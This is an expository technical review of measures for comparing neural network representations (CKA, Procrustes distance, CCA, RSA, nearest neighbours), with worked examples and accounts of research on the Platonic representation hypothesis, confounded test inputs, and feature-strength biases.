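*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, by Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), introduced CKA as a way to compare networks. They point out that tr(K_a K_b) also equals the sum of the squared inner products between every column of H_a and every column of H_b. In the example, the inner product is 4 for the two colour columns, 12 for the two shape columns and 0 for the mixed pairs, and 4² + 12² is again 160. Comparing how two networks relate their inputs is therefore equivalent to comparing their units, but only as a sum over all pairs, so CKA can be 1 for networks with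 different features.

### Procrustes distance and linear regression

Procrustes distance is the gap that remains between two sets of points after rotating one to fit the other as closely as possible:

d² = min over rotations R of ‖H_a − H_b R‖²

Researchers usually start by centring both tables and rescaling them to the same total size. If the layers differ in width, they add columns of zeros to the narrower layer's table. The distance then ranges from 0, a perfect match, to about 1.41, the worst possible. Networks A and B are 0.46 apart because no rotation can shrink the shape axis relative to the colour axis.

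Linear regression measures how well one network's units predict the other's. The score is the share of variance explained,

R² = 1 − min over W of ‖H_a − H_b W‖² / ‖H_a‖²

where W can be any matrix of weights. For A and B it is 1 in both directions, since dividing B's shape unit by 3 reproduces A exactly. The two directions can also give different answers. Network A perfectly predicts a network that has only the colour unit, but that network explains only half of A's variance.

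### Which changes each measure ignores

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is more permissive than any of these. It finds a pair of directions, one in each network, whose readings correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. The table shows how changing one network's activations affects each score. RSA here means correlating ordinary distances.

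| Change | RSA and linear CKA | Procrustes | Regression | CCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reordering the units | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Rotation | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Multiplying all units by one number | No effect | No effect after rescaling | No effect | No effect |
| Any invertible linear map | Can change the score | Can change the score | No effect in the predicting network only | No effect |

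An invertible linear map can mix, stretch and squeeze the units in any way that another linear map can reverse. A measure that ignores all such maps is useless when there are fewer inputs than units, even though ignoring them seems reasonable because the next layer can compensate with different weights and produce the same output.

Suppose a layer with two units gives two inputs the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), so that it barely separates them. If we subtract ten times the second unit from the first, then multiply the second by ten, the vectors become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. This map is invertible, so CCA must give both versions the same score. More generally, Kornblith and colleagues prove that if there are at least as many units as inputs and the inputs' vectors are linearly independent, some invertible map turns any such arrangement of the inputs into any other, so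 every network gets the same score. Some convolutional layers have more units than there are images in the training set, so collecting more inputs isn't always practical.

Kornblith and colleagues also argue that the scale of a direction carries information. Networks trained from different random weights develop similar high-variance directions, and gradient descent tends to learn along such directions first. If u_i and v_j are the principal components of the two networks, written as patterns across inputs, the numerator of CKA is

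Σ λ_i μ_j (u_i · v_j)²

where λ_i and μ_j are proportional to the variance each component explains. One form of CCA uses the same squared products without the weights, so a match between two tiny components counts as much as a match between the two largest. Whether that is a fault depends on the question. A low-variance direction can still matter a great deal to the output, and CKA will hardly register it.

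### Matching layers

The main evidence for CKA in 2019 was a layer-matching test. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, each starting from different random weights. For each layer of one copy, they found the most similar layer of another copy and counted the match as correct if the two were at the same depth.

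| Measure | Correct matches |
| --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| CKA with an RBF kernel | 80.6% to 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| CCA, two ways of averaging | 1.4% and 10.6% |
| SVCCA and PWCCA, two modified forms of CCA | 9.9% to 15.1% |

The RBF kernel replaces each inner product with exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two inputs, so only inputs that are close together count as similar. The narrowest kernel had the lowest score.

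The measures differed much less on Transformers. All of them matched layers fairly well, and one form of CCA did slightly better than linear CKA. The Transformer layers were all the same width, so differences in width may explain part of CCA's failure on the convolutional networks. The test checks only whether a measure ranks the right layer highest, so researchers can't use it to interpret a particular score, such as 0.8.

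CKA did find a problem in a network eight times deeper than the standard one, where more than half of the layers were very similar to the last. Probes trained on each layer confirmed the problem. They stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so the later layers were adding little.

### Benchmarks and failures

Later benchmarks test similarity measures on more kinds of network. *ReSi* (2024) uses cases where there is some independent basis for saying which networks are similar. According to *From Layers to Networks*, the benchmark covers 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs, with ten training runs for each setting. One kind of test takes the 45 pairs among the ten runs and checks whether a measure's scores track differences in the networks' accuracy or outputs. *From Layers to Networks* compared its own method with 24 existing measures and found that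 performance depended heavily on the task. These tests don't settle which measure is best, partly because the standard is debatable, since two networks can be equally accurate and still arrange their inputs differently.

CKA has a particular problem with small samples, because its score for unrelated networks isn't zero. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average score when the inputs of one network are in random order:

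√(p_a p_b) / (n − 1), where p = (tr K)² / tr(K²)

Here p is the layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions with substantial variance. Network A has p = 64/32 = 2, so with four inputs, the average CKA between A and a shuffled copy of itself is 2/3. For A and B the chance level is 0.52, which makes their score of 0.78 less impressive. If both layers have an effective dimension of 200, the chance level is 0.2 for 1,001 inputs and 0.02 for 10,001.

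A debiased version of CKA averages zero under shuffling, whatever the effective dimension. Researchers can also use more inputs. In a comparison of image models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most variants of CKA became stable at about 10,000 images, while the variant with a narrow RBF kernel needed 30,000.

Outliers can also dominate the score. Suppose one network has only a colour unit, with values 1, 1, −1 and −1 for the four inputs, and another has only a shape unit, with values 1, −1, 1 and −1. Their CKA is 0. Adding a fifth input that produces 20 in both networks raises it to 0.98, although their responses to the first four inputs are unchanged.

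Someone could therefore raise the CKA score by adding a shared outlier to the test inputs. They could lower it just as easily by rescaling a ReLU unit and adjusting its outgoing weights to compensate, which changes CKA but not the network's output. In a layer of 100 uncorrelated units with equal variance, scaling one unit up by a very large factor in this way lowers CKA between the old and new versions of the layer to about 0.1.

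### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) use these measures to argue that networks are converging on a single similarity structure. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this view, images and text are like shadows of one world, and larger models trained on more varied tasks recover more of that world. Huh and colleagues suggest that networks would converge because fewer representations are adequate for many tasks than for a few, larger models are better able to find the best solution, and training favours simple solutions.

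They also give a mathematical argument for an idealized world of discrete events. It concerns contrastive models, which learn to give a high inner product to observations that tend to occur close together in time. With enough data, the inner product of observations a and b approaches

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

plus a constant. If a and b occur together four times as often as chance predicts, for example, the logarithm is about 1.39. If every event produces exactly one image and one caption, images co-occur with the same frequencies as their captions, so an ideal image model and an ideal text model have the same similarity matrix up to a constant. Real captions leave out much of what a photograph shows, and it is hard to imagine a photograph that conveys a belief in free speech. Huh and colleagues accept that the argument doesn't strictly apply to such cases.

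Their experiments used mutual nearest neighbours instead of CKA. This measure finds each input's k nearest neighbours in both networks, computes the share that appear in both lists, and averages that share over the inputs. Among 78 image models, those that performed better on a range of visual tasks shared more neighbours with one another. To compare image models with language models, the experiments used Wikipedia pictures and their captions. Better language models shared more neighbours with image models, and in a separate experiment, more detailed captions also increased the overlap.

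But the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. This is still far above the chance level of about 0.01 for 1,024 pairs. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference between the models.

### Correcting for chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that much of the apparent convergence comes from model size. Larger models usually have wider layers, which raise the chance level of CKA. They also have more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Comparing more pairs raises the highest score expected by chance.

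To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle which caption goes with which image, recompute the highest score over all pairs of layers, and repeat this many times. They then find the threshold c that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. If the original score s is below c, the calibrated score is zero. Otherwise it is (s − c)/(1 − c). For example, a score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17.

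They applied this correction to 204 pairs of an image model and a language model, using 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and for Procrustes distance it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For mutual nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. That measure's chance level is k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on layer width, so the measure needed little correction.

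CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which is sensitive to short distances, showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and present it as a weaker form of the Platonic one, because two networks with identical distances must also have identical neighbours.

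### Whether the global trend disappears

Shi and colleagues dispute the result for CKA because the calibration can subtract the chance level of the wrong layer. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.3 and its threshold is 0.1, so its calibrated score is 0.22. A larger model has a best score of 0.4, from a layer whose threshold would be 0.1 if calibrated alone. But another of its layers has a very high effective dimension, which raises the threshold for the maximum to 0.3. The larger model's calibrated score is therefore only 0.14, whereas using the threshold of the layer that produced the best score would have given 0.33.

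They found that the threshold did follow the layer with the highest chance level in all four families of language model they tested. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the rank correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. In the Pythia family, where CKA rose faster than the threshold, the correlation barely changed. When the researchers fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, calibration did not reverse the trend in any family.

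This reopens the question of whether representations converge globally, but doesn't show that they do. Shi and colleagues had only three model sizes each for LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for any trend within those families to be statistically significant. Gröger and colleagues are still right that raw CKA scores from models of different sizes aren't comparable.

### Neighbours, trees and distances

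*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* also questions the contrast between local and global structure. Mutual nearest neighbours and CKA differ both in scale and in whether the sizes of the distances matter. To separate these differences, the paper introduces a global measure that ignores the sizes. It connects each network's inputs into a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that joins every input, and counts the links that two networks share. This score also tended to rise with model size after calibration.

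The researchers then required the lengths of the shared links to agree. At a setting where a 1% mismatch in length reduces a link's weight to 37%, the local score fell to 5.8% of its original value and the global score to 5.5%. Some fall was inevitable because the requirement can only reduce a link's weight. The trend with model size also flattened at both scales, which is more informative than the fall in scores.

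However, the spanning tree may capture less global structure than it seems to. If no two distances are equal, it always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that image and language models shared, so the tree score mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1.

The models differ in the order of many distances as well as in their sizes. Shi and colleagues tested this by predicting one model's squared distances from the other's, first with a straight line and then with any rising curve. If the models put all distances in the same order and only stretched them differently, a rising curve would fit exactly. For the typical pair of models, the curve explained only about 0.1% more of the discrepancy than the line did.

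### Coarse and fine agreement

Even the agreement about neighbours could be fairly superficial. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may just be the only other vehicle, which any competent model will find. In a set of millions, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for an image model, and a caption naming the same make for a language model. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by enlarging the set. With k = 10 neighbours, the overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 for 1,024 pairs to 0.008 for 15 million. The overlap remained stable when k was kept at 1% of the set. They conclude that the models share broad categories but not the finer arrangement within them. They also found that the advantage of stronger language models was much smaller with a million pairs.

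A larger set makes the test harder because the ten nearest neighbours are closer to the input. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to this change of scale. But their measurements suggest the change affects some pairs of models more than others. As they enlarged a set from 256 to 16,384 images, overlap hardly changed between language models that differed only in their random seeds. It fell moderately between image models and steeply between image and language models. This supports Koepke and colleagues' conclusion that agreement between image and language models is mostly coarse.

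The neighbour trend also depends on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme activation values before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues did the same, larger BLOOMZ language models agreed more with image models at the middle layer, with rank correlations of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mutual nearest neighbours. When they only rescaled each vector to length 1, larger models agreed less, and the correlations became −1.00 and −0.92. This result covers one model family at one layer, but there the treatment of a few very large values reversed the apparent trend.

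## Different features behind the same similarities

Two networks with the same similarity matrix K can have learned different features, even though CKA and Procrustes distance treat them as identical. The units of one network may respond to different inputs than the units of the other, or the test inputs may vary too little to show that the networks respond to different properties.

### Rotating a layer

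Rotating a layer's activations multiplies the table H by an orthogonal matrix Q, for which QQᵀ = I. The new similarity matrix is

(HQ)(HQ)ᵀ = HQQᵀHᵀ = HHᵀ = K

so K stays the same. The units do change, because each column of HQ is a weighted sum of the old columns and usually responds to different inputs from any of them. Many differently tuned sets of units therefore share one K, and nobody can work out from K alone which inputs activate each unit. Kriegeskorte and Wei make this argument about populations of neurons. They point out that the geometry doesn't determine whether a few selective neurons carry the information about some distinction or many neurons share it.

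Rotating the layer with a colour unit and a shape unit by 45 degrees gives two new units, (colour + shape)/√2 and (shape − colour)/√2.

| Input | Colour unit | Shape unit | Rotated unit 1 | Rotated unit 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red circle | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Red square | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Blue circle | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Blue square | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

Rotated unit 1 responds positively to red circles, negatively to blue squares, and not at all to the other two inputs. Someone who inspected single units would find a colour detector and a shape detector in the original layer, and detectors for particular combinations of colour and shape in the rotated one. But every entry of K is the same for both layers. For example, the inner product of the red circle and the blue square is still 1.41 × (−1.41) = −2, and that of the red circle and the red square is still 0.

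Rotation is the only thing that K leaves open. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, use the fact that Procrustes distance depends only on the two similarity matrices:

d² = tr K_a + tr K_b − 2 tr[(K_a^½ K_b K_a^½)^½]

The power ½ means a matrix square root. If both matrices equal K, the last trace is tr K and the distance is zero. A rotation then turns one table of activations exactly into the other, once the narrower table is padded with columns of zeros.

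### Features that rotate with the layer

One objection is that a feature is usually a direction, not a unit, and rotation moves directions without destroying them. If Hv gives the colour of each input, then multiplying HQ by Qᵀv gives the same values, because HQQᵀv = Hv. In the example, the colour direction (1, 0) becomes (0.71, −0.71). The red square's rotated vector is (0, −1.41), so its colour value is (−0.71) × (−1.41) = 1, as before. On this view, the two layers have the same features along different directions.

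Sparse autoencoders support the objection. Rotation turns each activation vector x into Qᵀx. Take any SAE for the original layer, and replace W_enc with W_enc Q, W_dec with QᵀW_dec, and b_dec with Qᵀb_dec. The new code is

f′ = ReLU(W_enc QQᵀx + b_enc) = f

and the new reconstruction is Qᵀx̂. Rotation preserves lengths, so the reconstruction error is the same, and so are the sparsity penalty and the lengths of the decoder's columns. Every SAE for one layer therefore has a counterpart for the other with the same loss, and the counterpart of the best SAE is also the best. The two have rotated dictionaries, but the same latents activate on the same inputs at the same strengths.

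The three-latent SAE from earlier shows this. Its input (1.3, 1.6) becomes (2.05, 0.21).

| Latent | Original direction | Rotated direction | Encoder output in both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) | 1.3 |
| B | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.6 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.99, 0.14) | 2.06 |

A TopK SAE with k = 1 would keep only C in both cases. Real SAEs wouldn't match each other this closely, because even two trained on the same layer learn partly different latents. That mismatch comes from SAE training rather than from a difference between the layers.

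The objection seems right. If features are directions, the full matrix of inner products loses only their alignment with units. But K still doesn't identify the features, because it treats every direction in the layer alike. Picking out one set of directions requires further constraints, such as sparsity.

Researchers rarely compare full matrices, though, and summaries of K lose far more information. Network B from the CKA example, whose shape unit has values of 3 and −3, scores 0.78 against network A, the original layer. A network whose colour unit has those values instead also scores 0.78 against A, but only 0.22 against B, so a score of 0.78 against A isn't enough to tell which property is stronger. A two-dimensional map also distorts many of the distances between inputs. Using only a few inputs loses even more information. With two inputs, CKA is 1 for any two networks that distinguish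 them at all.

### Whether the unit axes matter

Even if rotation preserves every direction, it can change what the network computes next. Suppose the next step applies ReLU to each unit. The original layer's vectors for the red square and the blue square, (1, −1) and (−1, −1), become (1, 0) and (0, 0). The rotated vectors, (0, −1.41) and (−1.41, 0), both become (0, 0), which erases the difference between the two squares. The two layers had the same K before ReLU but not after it. If the next step instead multiplies by a weight matrix, different weights can undo the rotation, so the choice of axes matters less.

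This suggests that training might favour some axes over others. If it did not, the units of two independently trained networks should match no better than randomly rotated axes would. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) looked for such axes in recordings from several brain systems and in convolutional networks trained on natural images or sounds. They report that the axes were consistent between individuals and between networks with different architectures and training objectives. The axes of brains and networks also agreed when both handled the same kind of input.

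Khosla and colleagues also report that these axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring to later neurons, and that they improve generalization under biologically realistic constraints. Their measures of axis alignment could distinguish between models of the brain that standard measures scored about equally. The work is a conference poster whose abstract gives no effect sizes. It is evidence that the axes are not arbitrary, but it doesn't establish how closely they agree.

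*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* notes that artificial networks, like brains, develop units selective for categories such as faces or food, although nothing in their training marks these categories as important to humans. The categories' importance to people therefore may not explain why brains have such neurons. The study tests another explanation, that privileged axes improve performance because functions such as ReLU break the symmetry between rotations. The researchers trained networks to classify CIFAR-10 images while pushing their axes either towards or away from those of a reference network. This is a better test than comparing finished networks because it changes the axes deliberately.

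Networks can also differ in how many units they use to represent the same geometry. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) measures this by randomly dividing a layer's units into two halves, using each half to compute the cosine distances between inputs, and taking the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. The stability score is the average correlation over repeated random divisions, usually 30.

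The layer with one colour unit and one shape unit has a score of −0.5, because one half contains only colour and the other only shape. A second layer with two colour units and two shape units, all with values of 0.71 and −0.71, has the same K. Its units can be divided into pairs in three ways. One separates colour from shape and gives −0.5, and the other two put one unit of each kind in each half and give 1, so the average is 0.5. A researcher who could record only half of the units would usually recover the full geometry of the second layer but never that of the first.

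In a larger demonstration, Raju rotated a stable representation so that its axes lined up with its principal components. The stability score fell from 0.903 to nearly zero, while CKA between the two versions remained 1.000. Because one version was a rotated copy of the other, the result doesn't show that trained networks with equal geometry differ this much in stability. But trained networks do vary in stability. Among 170 vision models, DINOv2, whose representations transfer well to new tasks, was in the bottom quarter for stability on five of six datasets.

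A low score is therefore more useful as a warning about methods that use only some of the units, and is not a sign of a poor representation. Raju trained linear probes on random subsets of units and measured how much their performance varied. When the analysis controlled for how well the representation suited the task, higher stability was associated with less variation on five of the six datasets. Suitability for the task predicted variation more consistently, with an effect on all six.

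### Test inputs with correlated properties

Two networks can also have matching similarities while representing different properties. Suppose one network has only a colour unit, another has only a shape unit, and all the test inputs are red circles and blue squares. Both units respond with 1 to every red circle and −1 to every blue square, so the two similarity matrices are identical. The networks differ by more than a rotation, because the one with the colour unit has no direction for shape. Adding a red square would expose the difference, since the first network would group it with the red circles and the second with the blue squares.

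Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call a false match of this kind a mimic effect. They also describe a modulation effect, in which the score for the same two systems depends on the test inputs. They first produced both effects with points on a plane, using one system that compared points by distance and another that compared them by angle. With 50 points around (1, 8) and 50 around (8, 1), the systems' similarity matrices were highly correlated because the two clusters differed in both position and angle. When they moved the clusters to (1, 1) and (8, 8), which lie in the same direction from the origin, the correlation was low.

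The next experiment used VGG-16, an image classifier, and the ten categories of CIFAR-10. Dujmović and colleagues trained one network normally and measured the distances between categories in its last convolutional layer. They then added a single coloured pixel to every image, in a position that depended only on the category. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them had a rank correlation of over 0.90 with the distances between categories in the normal network. A second network, trained on these images, classified them perfectly but was close to chance when the pixel was missing, whereas the normal network did not use the pixel.

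When the test images contained the pixel, the RSA score between these two networks was close to the ceiling and comparable to the score between two normally trained networks. When the images lacked the pixel, the score was low. It was also much lower for networks trained with pixel positions that were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the normal network's distances. These results rule out the possibility that the two networks had learned the same representation and differed only in their final classification step. However, the test used the five most typical images from each category, which probably made the categories tidier than usual.

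Dujmović and colleagues repeated the experiment with recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognizing objects. The animals had seen 3,200 images from eight categories. The networks that relied on the added marker, now a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, started from random weights, so they couldn't have learned useful features from earlier training on photographs. With suitably placed patches, their RSA scores with the macaque recordings matched those of a network trained on ordinary images, though this doesn't mean that either kind of network matched the brain perfectly.

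These positions are contrived, since the researchers fitted them to the system they wanted to mimic. The last experiment used recordings from human inferior temporal cortex and six categories of image, including human faces, animal bodies and natural objects. Instead of fitting the pixel positions, the researchers chose them by hand to follow the hierarchy of categories. For example, they placed the pixels for living things closer to one another than to those for inanimate objects. Across five such arrangements, networks that relied on the pixel had about the same RSA score with the human recordings as normally trained networks. Random positions gave a significantly lower score.

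Dogs and cats resemble each other more than they resemble aeroplanes in shape, texture and colour, so a system that uses only texture could arrange the categories much like one that uses only shape. This makes false matches more plausible outside the laboratory. However, as Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments don't show that any published comparison of brains and networks depends on such a confound. They add that finding one among the many properties of natural images would be difficult.

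One possible reply is a form of holism, on which a representation is only a set of similarities, so two systems with the same geometry represent the inputs in the same way by definition. This view avoids the charge that the match is false, but not the modulation effect, because the two systems would then represent the world alike for one set of pictures and differently for another. It also leaves aside questions that many researchers want to answer, such as whether a system recognizes objects by shape or texture.

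The practical remedy is to vary the properties independently. A test set with red squares as well as red circles separates colour from shape, and would also reveal that the probe from earlier had learned a mixture of the two. *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the work, encourages researchers to focus on studies that manipulate images in theoretically motivated ways. Researchers can also choose images for which two candidate models predict different similarities.

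### Decodable information

Equal geometry does guarantee that the same information is available to a linear decoder. Suppose a researcher assigns each of n inputs a number, collects these numbers in a vector z, and fits weights w that minimize

(1/n)‖z − Hw‖² + λ‖w‖²

This is ridge regression. If the columns of H have a mean of zero, the fitted predictions are

Hw = K(K + nλI)⁻¹z

The formula contains K but not H, so two layers with the same K give identical predictions for every z. In the four-input example with λ = 0.25, the predictions for colour are 0.8 and −0.8 in both the original and the rotated layer. K also determines how easily a decoder can read each property. If the shape unit has values of 3 and −3, the predictions for shape are 0.97 and −0.97, because the decoder can use smaller weights, which reduces the penalty.

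Kriegeskorte and Wei reach a similar conclusion for noisy neurons. If the noise is Gaussian, equally strong in every direction and the same for every stimulus, the geometry determines how much information the responses carry about the stimulus and how precisely they distinguish neighbouring stimuli. Two representations with the same geometry also meet the information-based definition of similarity in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, because each is a rotation of the other and can be computed exactly from it.

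Real networks rarely have equal matrices, so Harvey and colleagues also ask what a similarity score implies about decoding. If the decoder maximizes its agreement with z and is penalized only for large weights, its readout is proportional to Kz. The agreement between two networks' readouts is then proportional to zᵀK_aK_bz. Averaging over random targets with uncorrelated entries of equal variance gives tr(K_aK_b), the numerator of CKA. Linear CKA is therefore the average agreement between the two networks' best readouts, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Penalizing the size of the readout instead of the weights gives a form of CCA.

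The average can hide the property that a researcher cares about. Network A and a network with only a colour unit have a CKA of 0.71, although no decoder can read shape from the second. Random targets also include many arbitrary groupings of the inputs that nobody would want to decode. Harvey and colleagues suggest that future work could use fixed sets of targets chosen for a particular comparison. These would probably be more informative when the researcher has a specific property in mind.

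Procrustes distance gives a stronger guarantee. Harvey and colleagues prove that if it is small, after suitable normalization, the average difference between the two networks' readouts must also be small. The reverse holds only if the similarity matrices differ along few dimensions. Suppose both matrices have a trace of 1 and the average squared difference between readouts is 0.02. If the matrices differ along effectively two dimensions, the Procrustes distance is at most 0.45. If they differ along 50, the bound allows a distance of up to 1, where the maximum possible is 1.41. Many small differences in geometry can therefore add up to a large Procrustes distance while the readouts stay similar on average.

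### From similar representations to shared algorithms

Two networks could contain the same decodable information and still use it differently. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask when similar representations imply that two networks carry out the same algorithm. They call a high-level description of the algorithm an interpretation, and each circuit that carries it out an implementation. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. The distance between two interpretations, d_interp, is the furthest that any implementation of one lies from the nearest implementation of the other.

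Their measure of representational distance, d_repr, is the error left after predicting each network's activations linearly from the other's. This is more permissive than comparing K, since it ignores stretching as well as rotation. Under several assumptions, they prove an upper bound,

d_interp ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + d_repr + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ

and a lower bound,

d_interp ≥ (d_repr − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1)

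Each κ measures how much the implementations of one interpretation can differ. The δ terms measure how far each network's representations depart from a linear relationship with its output, and Δ is an upper bound on the difference between the two networks' outputs. ω is the error in recovering the relevant parts of a circuit from its representations, and L bounds how much a small change in the circuit can change the representations.

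Because of the κ terms, even perfect similarity may guarantee little. If κ₁ and κ₂ are both 1, the other error terms add up to 0.1, and d_repr is zero, the upper bound is still 2.1, so the algorithms could be quite different. A vague interpretation such as "classifies the image correctly" can be implemented in very different ways, so its κ is large. The lower bound gives firmer evidence of a difference. If d_repr is 0.5, δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ is 0.1, and L is 3, the interpretations must be at least 0.1 apart.

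The bounds are hard to compute for real networks, so Sun and Toneva also propose a practical test called congruity. They make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They check whether a network's representations are closer to its own variant's than to the other network's. If the two networks share an algorithm, this should happen about half the time, which gives a score of 1, while a score of 0 means it always happens.

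They first tried this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and averaged only 0.01 between sorting and counting. A similarity measure could therefore separate networks that produced nearly the same answers in different ways.

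The test also worked fairly well on language models. Sun and Toneva used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models another. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. But two Pythia models had unexpectedly high congruity with GPT-2 models, and the researchers could only suggest a possible reason.

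Measuring congruity requires knowing which components the network can do without, though not a description of the algorithm. For the sentence task, Sun and Toneva took this information from the earlier circuit studies, so the method still depended on someone having analysed the networks' internals. The method also compares each network with its own variants, which provides evidence that a single similarity score between two networks doesn't.

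## Different similarities behind the same computation

Two networks can compute the same outputs from the same features and still get a low similarity score. This can happen when the networks represent the features at different strengths, when a symmetry in the inputs lets the units divide up the inputs in several equivalent ways, or when many different hidden-layer representations can solve the task.

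### Feature strength

A feature's strength is the share of the variance in a layer's activations that its value explains. To measure it, researchers centre the activations and the feature's values, find the direction w that best predicts each activation vector h_i from the value f_i, and compute

strength = 1 − Σ ‖h_i − f_i w‖² / Σ ‖h_i‖²

Suppose the layer's colour unit takes the values 3 and −3, and its shape unit takes the values 1 and −1. Every activation vector has a squared length of 10. Colour accounts for 9 of this and shape for 1, so their strengths are 0.9 and 0.1. The next layer can still read both properties without error by using a larger weight for shape.

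If features are uncorrelated and their directions are perpendicular, linear CKA is the cosine similarity between the two networks' lists of feature strengths. The table compares this layer with three others on the usual four inputs, using CKA and RSA (the Pearson correlation between distances).

| Other network | CKA | RSA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour only | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Shape only | 0.11 | −0.44 |
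| Colour at 1, shape at 3 | 0.22 | −0.38 |

The network in the last row has exactly the same features as the first layer, but its CKA is below 0.41, the average for the two if one received the inputs in random order. The colour-only network can't distinguish a circle from a square, yet its CKA is nearly perfect. Linear regression gives the last row a perfect score, but the colour-only network still explains 90% of the variance in the first layer, so a researcher could easily overlook that it doesn't represent shape.

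### An easy feature and a hard one

Ordinary training can produce strengths as unequal as these. Hermann and Lampinen first reported this in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), after training small networks on lists of 32 bits. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature, but the other required several layers. A network that had learned to report both features had a similarity matrix much like that of a network trained only on the easy one.

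In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) studied the effect in more detail. Their first network also received 32 bits. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard feature was the parity of four others (1 if an odd number of them are 1). The other 27 bits were noise. The network had a separate output for each feature, so both mattered equally to the task, and it reached perfect accuracy on new inputs for both.

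*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up aimed at neuroscientists, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the outputs, while the hard feature explained only about 5%. If these two features were the only source of variance, the network would have a CKA of 0.995 with a network that represented only the easy feature and 0.10 with one that represented only the hard feature.

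When the researchers plotted the top two principal components, the perpendicular directions with the most variance, the inputs formed two clusters that matched the easy feature exactly. The hard feature had no visible effect. They then kept only the top components and ran the rest of the network. With two components, the network still computed the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Maps made with t-SNE showed the hard feature somewhat better, though this advantage disappeared once the network had learned enough easy features.

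A weak feature can still be essential to the output. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the average activations with a feature present and with it absent, then added it to the activations or subtracted it from them. This could reverse the network's answer about either feature for every input without changing its answers about the other, unless the change along the hard feature's direction was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller change than the easy one, as its lower variance would suggest.

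The same imbalance could affect sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because their training rewards accurate reconstruction. An SAE with no latent for shape could still explain 90% of the variance in the colour and shape layer. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that SAEs may miss weak features for this reason, but they did not train any SAEs to test this.

### Why some features are stronger

One explanation is that networks learn easy features first. A linear probe could read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, so there was little left to learn about it. To separate the effects of order and difficulty, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on one feature until they mastered it, then added the other. Starting with the easy feature made little difference, since networks learn it first anyway. Starting with the hard feature narrowed the gap, but the easy feature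 remained stronger.

Another explanation is that a network can compute a hard feature in more ways than an easy one. To work out whether exactly one of X and Y is true, it can check that at least one is true and that they are not both true. Or it can check for X without Y and for Y without X. Each method produces its own intermediate results, which account for variance that the final answer doesn't explain.

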